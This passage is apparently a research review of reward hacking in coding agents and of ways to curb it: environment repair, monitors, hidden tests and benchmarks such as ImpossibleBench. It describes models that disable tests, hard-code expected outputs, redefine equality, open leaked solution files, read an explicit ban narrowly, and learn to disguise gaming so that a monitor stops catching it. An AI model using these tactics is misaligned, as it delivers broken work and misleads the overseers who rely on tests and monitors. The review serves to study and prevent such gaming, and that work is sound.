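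The fine-tuning examples also influenced which shortcut a model learned. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to game the test through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the problem into one it could solve. The fine-tuning examples had all passed, so checking whether examples pass is not enough to filter out bad ones.

### Repairing the tests during training

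The developer also can't find the problem by watching the reward. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the training record looks the same whether all the accepted programs are correct or some are wrong, so detecting the errors requires outside information. In their digit task, they checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, which raised final correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%.

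In the Tencent paper *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) get this information during GRPO by running programs in different conditions, then use it to fix the tests.

1. It scores every attempt with the current tests and leaves the reward alone, even if the attempt looks suspicious.
2. It checks passing attempts for signs of gaming, such as edits to the tests or a different result in a clean copy of the environment.
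3. For each suspicious attempt, another model, Qwen3-32B, proposes a repair to the environment.
4. The system accepts the repair only if the task description stays the same, the suspicious program now fails, and known good solutions still pass.
5. It uses the repaired version in later steps and tries the same repair on similar repositories.

The fourth step protects against false alarms. If the suspicious program was correct, a repair that makes it fail should make the other correct solutions fail too, so the system rejects the repair. This assumes that the tests treat all correct solutions alike.

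When a task's only weakness is that it has too few tests, the system runs several passing programs on new inputs and checks whether their outputs differ. In the task of computing a median, for example, a correct function and the one with the even-length bug might both pass three tests that use odd-length lists. Given [1,2,3,4], the correct function returns 2.5 and the other returns 3. The repair model can then turn that input into a new test, using a reference solution to get the expected output. On tasks with only this weakness, the method cut gaming about tenfold.

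For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 repositories for 160 steps. They first fine-tuned it on 8,000 ordinary attempts and 3,000 examples of gaming, so the experiment tests whether repair stops a known habit from returning. The table shows the percentage of training attempts that passed the visible tests but failed a separate correctness check, followed by true scores on 120 held-out tasks, also as percentages.

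| Response to gaming | Gaming during training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 9.5 | 21.7 |
| Penalty from a model that reads the whole output | 39.6 | 11.6 | 24.2 |
| Penalty from a model that reads only the code | 0.25 | 17.5 | 39.2 |
| Penalty from execution checks | 0.14 | 16.0 | 38.3 |
| Remove flagged tasks | 44.6 | 9.6 | 21.7 |
| Ignore flagged attempts | 0.23 | 18.0 | 40.0 |
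| Repair the environment | 0.06 | 19.7 | 46.7 |

When nothing was done about it, gaming stayed rare for about 50 steps, then surged, reaching 66% in the last ten steps. A steady rise in log odds looks like this. If a shortcut starts at 0.1% of attempts and its log odds rise steadily, reaching 10% takes two-thirds as long as reaching 50%, so a short trial run could easily end before the problem is visible.

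The penalty based on the whole output failed because the policy learned to disguise its gaming, and the monitor caught less than 1% of it after step 67. A monitor that saw only the code didn't have this problem, presumably because the policy could no longer mislead it with a harmless-sounding explanation. Removing flagged tasks also failed, since it left only 5 of the 256 repositories in training.

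Three simpler methods also brought gaming below 0.3%, so repair's drop from 36.9% to 0.06% does little to distinguish it. Its advantage is clearer on the held-out tasks, where it solved 56 of 120 within eight attempts, compared with 46 for a penalty based on the same execution checks and 48 for ignoring flagged attempts. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to false alarms, which take reward away from correct programs under a penalty, and to ignoring flagged attempts, which removes training signal on hard tasks.

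The study's significance tests, with p-values of about 0.015 and 0.043 for these two comparisons, account for variation between tasks but not between training runs. Its 20 runs are spread over many conditions, so they aren't 20 repetitions of the main result.

Another approach is to let the model learn some shortcuts and try to remove them afterwards. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) send the weight updates from detected gaming into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, deleting these parameters could also remove forms of gaming that the monitors couldn't detect.

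### Evidence from larger models

Gaming also occurs in frontier models, not only in small models in artificial environments. Hu and colleagues note on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported it in the model cards of recent frontier models.

*The Verification Horizon* reports that, in a large training effort, the Qwen team filtered out tasks whose instructions and tests didn't match and monitored what agents did during each attempt. On three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks resolved through gaming fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all tasks, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, and a team that looked only at that total would have thought its model had become worse.

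A task that seems hard may instead be faulty. In the filtering, tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. An honest attempt at such a task may have almost no chance of a reward, so a shortcut is the only behaviour that training can reinforce.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether frontier models look for answers even when there are none to find. Gui gave the models unseen problems in an environment that offered no way to look up the solution. Nearly every model still searched for it, first in the project's history and then more widely in the file system. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went, but the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

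The rate model predicts this pattern if training environments leaked answers, because a shortcut has its largest advantage where honest attempts usually fail. Gui argues that the models learned the behaviour in such environments. But the experiment covered only finished models, so it can't rule out other origins. Searching a project's history is also a normal way to investigate a bug, so a model could have learned the habit from human programmers and used it more when it was stuck. Comparing how checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning behave on the same problems would help separate the two explanations.

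## How the detail of feedback changes the rate of gaming

If agents take shortcuts mainly when honest attempts fail, a more informative error report should reduce gaming, because it makes an honest solution easier to find. But the same report may contain the tests' expected outputs, which the agent can copy into its program. The net effect depends on what the report contains and which tests determine the reward.

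### One report, two ways to pass

Suppose the median function fails its three even-length tests and the model gets another try. It can add a branch for even lengths, or it can add three special cases like this one:

```python
if values == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    return 2.5
```

In the rate model from the previous section, a shortcut becomes more common relative to honest attempts if it earns more reward on average than they do. The table shows the shortcut's lead, which is this difference in average reward, in four situations. The success rates for the honest repair are invented.

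| Report | Tests that set the reward | Honest repair | Special cases | Shortcut's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "failed" | the same ten | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Three failing cases with expected outputs | the same ten | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| A correct critique | the same ten | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Three failing cases with expected outputs | new ones | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The failing cases help the honest repair, but they help the shortcut more, because it now passes every time. Even if every honest repair succeeded, the two would only be tied. The critique states the rule without any expected outputs, so it helps only the honest repair. (Some critiques do reveal expected outputs, as a few did in Song and colleagues' experiments.) In the last row, the report is as detailed as before, but the code is scored on new inputs, so special cases for the old ones earn nothing.

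Real models write both kinds of shortcut that visible tests allow. In one example from Khalifa and colleagues, a trained Qwen3-8B could see two tests for the function it had to write. Its function returned 6 for [1,2,3] and 14 for [1,4,9], as the tests required, and 0 for everything else. Another trained model had to find the largest divisor of n smaller than n. Both visible tests used prime numbers, for which the answer is 1, so it wrote a function that always returns 1.

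The second shortcut depends on badly chosen test inputs. Lu and colleagues saw a subtler version in a number problem whose two public examples were 3 and 7, both with the answer 1. The policy learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. The tests that their system added during training removed most of this gaming. A test such as 15 would both rule out the false formula and give a model that isn't gaming the tests more information about the task, so in this respect the same change improves feedback and reduces gaming.

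Adding detail to the reward gives the model a different way to game it. Suppose a designer adds 0.1 to a pass-fail reward for every edge case that the model mentions in a comment. A buggy median function with eleven such comments would earn 1.1, more than a correct function with none. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports nearly the same problem in a model that writes critiques, though not of code. One early reward measured how many of a human critique's points the model's critique covered. The model learned to write far too many points, which raised its training reward and lowered its benchmark scores. When the measure also penalised irrelevant points, the model eventually learned to repeat identical critiques. Its reward for the critiques rose while its reward for correct final answers fell.

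### Tasks that no honest program can pass

The clearest measurements of how feedback affects gaming come from models that are no longer being trained. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for the median of a list, while an altered test requires 3.5 for [1,2,3,4], whose median is 2.5. A correct function fails this test, so any program that passes must have violated the instructions. A model's cheating rate is the share of these altered tasks that it passes.

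The benchmark has two versions of each task. One changes a single expected output, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt tells the model to follow the instructions if they conflict with the tests, to stop and explain the problem, and not to edit the tests. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed output and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote special cases, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls so that the same input could produce different outputs.

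By default, the agents could read and edit the tests. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to near zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still write special cases or redefine comparisons.

Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing agents one submission with allowing them several, with feedback on the tests they had failed. With several submissions, the average pass rate across all models rose from 80% to 83% on solvable tasks, and the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38% on tasks with contradictory tests. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra tries. However, the agents could already read the tests, so they can't have learned much about the expected outputs from the feedback. The increase in cheating may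 therefore come mostly from repeated failure, which is also Zhong and colleagues' explanation.

The two changes can't be combined into a net effect. No honest program can pass an impossible task, so feedback can't reduce cheating on these tasks by making an honest solution easier to find. The cheating rate therefore reflects the harm that feedback can do but not this main benefit.

Giving agents a way to opt out of a task affected cheating much more than removing feedback did. When agents could submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the solvable tasks dropped only a little. A training reward would have to give some credit for a justified flag, because an agent that gets zero for stopping has no incentive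 to stop rather than try a shortcut.

### When the instructions name the shortcut

A more recent benchmark tests whether agents look up answers on tasks that they could solve honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) takes 89 terminal and coding tasks and adds a folder called `admin` to each, containing the reference solution and the tests. Software records whenever the agent opens either. The instructions range from no warning to an explicit ban. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

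| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended shortcuts | There may be a leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the five models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and mentioning a leak brought it below 6%. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened the files more often with either warning than with none. In one run under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 ran the solution script and then reasoned that the ban covered only reading. Developers can write the most effective warnings only for shortcuts they already know about, so Roth and colleagues treat the general warning as the most realistic case.

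The figures for runs without a warning probably overstate deliberate gaming, because the folder's README, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. However, the software detects only the planted shortcuts, so it misses any others.

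In the runs with the general warning, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, which fits the rate model. *ImpossibleBench* shows the opposite, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks. On impossible tasks, honest work earns nothing even if the original was easy, so difficulty mainly makes the shortcut harder to write.

Half of the agents that opened the files did so in the first quarter of their run. Many agents find the answers while they are still exploring, so repeated failure can't be the only trigger.

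Roth and colleagues also ran *ImpossibleBench* on the four models other than Gemini. These cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks, so the problem persists in newer models. GLM-5.2 cheated least often, although it had opened the planted files more often than the other three. How often a model fits contradictory tests is evidently a poor guide to whether it will read a leaked solution.

### Many rounds of feedback from visible tests

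*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the many rounds of feedback in a long coding task lead an agent to turn an early shortcut into a working program. It uses 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine the same features, as real use would, without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test might check both in one query.

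Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower than its visible scores with all three methods of organising its revisions. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and widened it in several settings. Among the worst runs, measured at the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

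Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary bugs in how features work together. In at least one clear case of reward hacking, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines built around a table of the test inputs. The experiments show that detailed feedback on visible tests is not enough to prevent gaming. None of them reduced the detail of the feedback, so they don't show whether detailed feedback causes any gaming.

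### Judges and teachers that reward the wrong text

A test suite checks only what a program does, but a language model that judges an answer also reads text the agent has written, which the agent can learn to exploit. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, observed this while training an agent on phone-assistant tasks, not code. The reward depended partly on a judge that compared the agent's message with a reference answer. In tasks that only required finding and reporting a fact, the agent learned to fill its message with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. In one example, the agent had to name the person who appeared in most of the user's calendar events. It began a normal answer, then switched to nested template code. Adding a general check on the style of the message stopped this exploit.

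A more accurate judge reduces gaming but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions, using two different judges to grade answers against checklists. One judge agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the other agreed on 92%. Training against the more accurate judge produced less gaming, but throughout the run that judge newly credited some checklist items that the panel rejected.

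The same weakness would affect a code agent whose reward includes a written review, because the agent writes the comments and explanations that the reviewer reads. The policy misled Lu and colleagues' whole-output monitor in a similar way.

In distillation, a teacher model takes the place of the judge. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a fixed teacher that scores the student's own answers to mathematics problems, and found that the teacher can give high scores to text it would hardly ever write itself. As in SDPO, a token's advantage is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's, and repetitive text can score well. In an invented example, an answer has begun to repeat a sentence. The teacher might give the next repeated word a probability of 0.99 and the student 0.90, for an advantage of +0.10. At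 a sound but unexpected step in an argument, the teacher might give the next word 0.40 and the student 0.60, for an advantage of −0.41.

When Qwen3-4B taught the untuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 99.4% of the student's answers ended up hitting the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. Before training, the student's answers with the highest advantages were already long and repetitive, and hardly any of them were correct. The student's accuracy still rose from 0.2% to 5.4%. Ignoring answers that hit the length limit raised its average on four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%. Distillation worked well with another teacher and student, and none of these problems occurred.

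These experiments used small models and no code, but they are relevant to SDPO because its teacher also scores text that the student wrote. Adding an error report to the teacher's prompt gives the teacher more information about the task, but the loss does not measure whether the text it scores highly would pass the tests.

### Shortcuts written in plain language

Detailed feedback can also train a prompt instead of a model's weights, as GEPA does. A shortcut learned this way may appear in the prompt as an ordinary sentence. For the median task, GEPA might add the instruction "for [1,2,3,4], return 2.5", which a developer could read and delete. The same shortcut in a model's weights would be much harder to find.

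*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested this idea in three settings with flawed rewards, none of which involved code. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model had to give that answer to earn the reward. In another, the reward favoured agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. In the third, the model had to build a chain of words and criticise its own work, but a judge gave higher scores when the model left the criticism out.

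One study compared prompts written by GEPA with the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. For each gamed answer, another model checked whether the prompt or the reasoning stated the strategy for gaming the reward. Among systems that gamed the reward often, the prompts stated the strategy more consistently than the reasoning did. The prompts also tended to describe it in detail, while the trained models mentioned it only in passing. A language model given the strategy to look for could remove it from the prompt, which reduced gaming and improved performance on the intended task.

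Optimizing a prompt makes gaming easier to see and undo, but it doesn't make gaming less likely. In most of the experiments, Biddulph and Carroll had to ask the prompt-writing model for exploits because it seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. The shortcuts were also simple enough for a model to use without reasoning about them. A complicated exploit of a test suite usually requires explicit reasoning, and in that case they expect a prompt to be about as revealing as the reasoning. A few prompts also led to gaming without stating the strategy.

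### Separating the report from the reward

The last row of the first table suggests a way to keep detailed feedback without rewarding special cases. The model reads diagnostics from public tests, and a pass-fail result that includes hidden tests sets the reward. RLEF works this way. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) uses the public tests for both the diagnostics and the reward, and the private tests only to measure the result. Because the private tests don't affect the reward, they can't discourage hard-coding during training, only reveal it afterward.

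Hidden tests catch simple hard-coding very well. *X-Coder* (2026), a project on competitive programming, reports a manual check of 700 programs that a model wrote after reinforcement learning. Of these, 56 contained hard-coded sample cases and four returned a constant or a crude guess. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct general solution.

The reward should also be all-or-nothing. Suppose the median task has ten public and ten hidden tests, and the buggy function fails three in each set. A pass-rate reward over all 20 tests gives the buggy function 0.7 and the version with special cases for the public tests 0.85, so the special cases still raise the reward even though half of the tests are hidden. With an all-or-nothing reward, both versions get 0.

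A count of passed tests can also reveal the hidden answers. Suppose there are ten hidden tests with yes-or-no answers, and a program can tell which test is running, perhaps by counting calls, as one model did in *ImpossibleBench*. Finding all ten answers might take 1,024 tries with a pass-fail result, but it takes at most 11 with a count, because the answers can be changed one at a time. Reinforcement learning would not search so systematically, but a reward based on the count would still rise with each correct answer the model memorised.

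Agents can game even a pass-fail score from hidden tests in several ways. A copied repair scores the same as one the agent wrote. For example, a corrected median function copied from a later commit passes every hidden test, which is why *The Verification Horizon* also recommends monitoring the agent's actions. An agent with a shell may also find the hidden tests on disk. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, agents opened the tests more often than the solutions.

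The hidden tests may also be too weak to reject some wrong programs. In simulations by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose along with the reward when 10% of the responses that initially passed were wrong, but fell from the start when half were. If the hidden tests accept wrong programs, a detailed report could therefore do lasting harm by making those programs more common early in training. However, the simulations used an abstract choice among responses, not programs.

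Separation protects least when the report becomes a training target. In the earlier SDPO example, the failing case led the teacher to favour `if`. That token could begin a legitimate branch, `if len(values) % 2 == 0`, or a special case, `if values == [1, 2, 3, 4]`. The update makes `if` more probable either way, without requiring the code that follows to earn a reward. Robert and Qader consider information given to a teacher riskier the more it presupposes the solution. By that standard, an expected output is safer than a complete solution but riskier than a verdict.

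Hard-coding does not seem to explain SDPO's main result, since most of the gain remained on unseen tests of the same problems. But a teacher given only failing cases, without any correct attempts, might produce more hard-coding.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published training experiment appears to have varied only the detail of the diagnostic text and measured how fast gaming developed. The closest experiment, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), varied the reward while training Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could replace the function that runs the tests. Gaming appeared slightly later with a pass-rate reward than with a binary one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Replacing the function doesn't require knowing the expected outputs, so varying the diagnostic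 text might have had no effect in that environment either.

They also found that including easier problems in the training set reduced gaming, which supports the argument that detailed feedback can help. If a good error report makes a hard problem easier, it might also reduce gaming, though nobody has tested this.

COBALT gives some evidence for the opposite argument, that detailed feedback increases gaming. Chen and colleagues found that training on test reports made a model more likely to hard-code an answer when a report was wrong. They did not train a model on less detailed reports for comparison, so the cause could be either the expected outputs in the reports or practice at revising code. The RLEF experiment that removed the error text did include a suitable comparison, but it measured accuracy, not gaming. Its hidden tests would also have left most hard-coding unrewarded.

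One direct test would be to train the same model on the same tasks with four kinds of report: a verdict, the failing input, the failing input with its expected output, and a critique. Half of the runs would be rewarded for passing the tests in the reports and half for passing hidden tests, with a separate correctness check that training never uses. If the rate model is right, expected outputs should increase gaming when the reward comes from the reported tests and make little difference when it comes from hidden tests. The runs would have to be long, since gaming can stay rare at first and then surge, as it did in Lu and colleagues' unprotected run.
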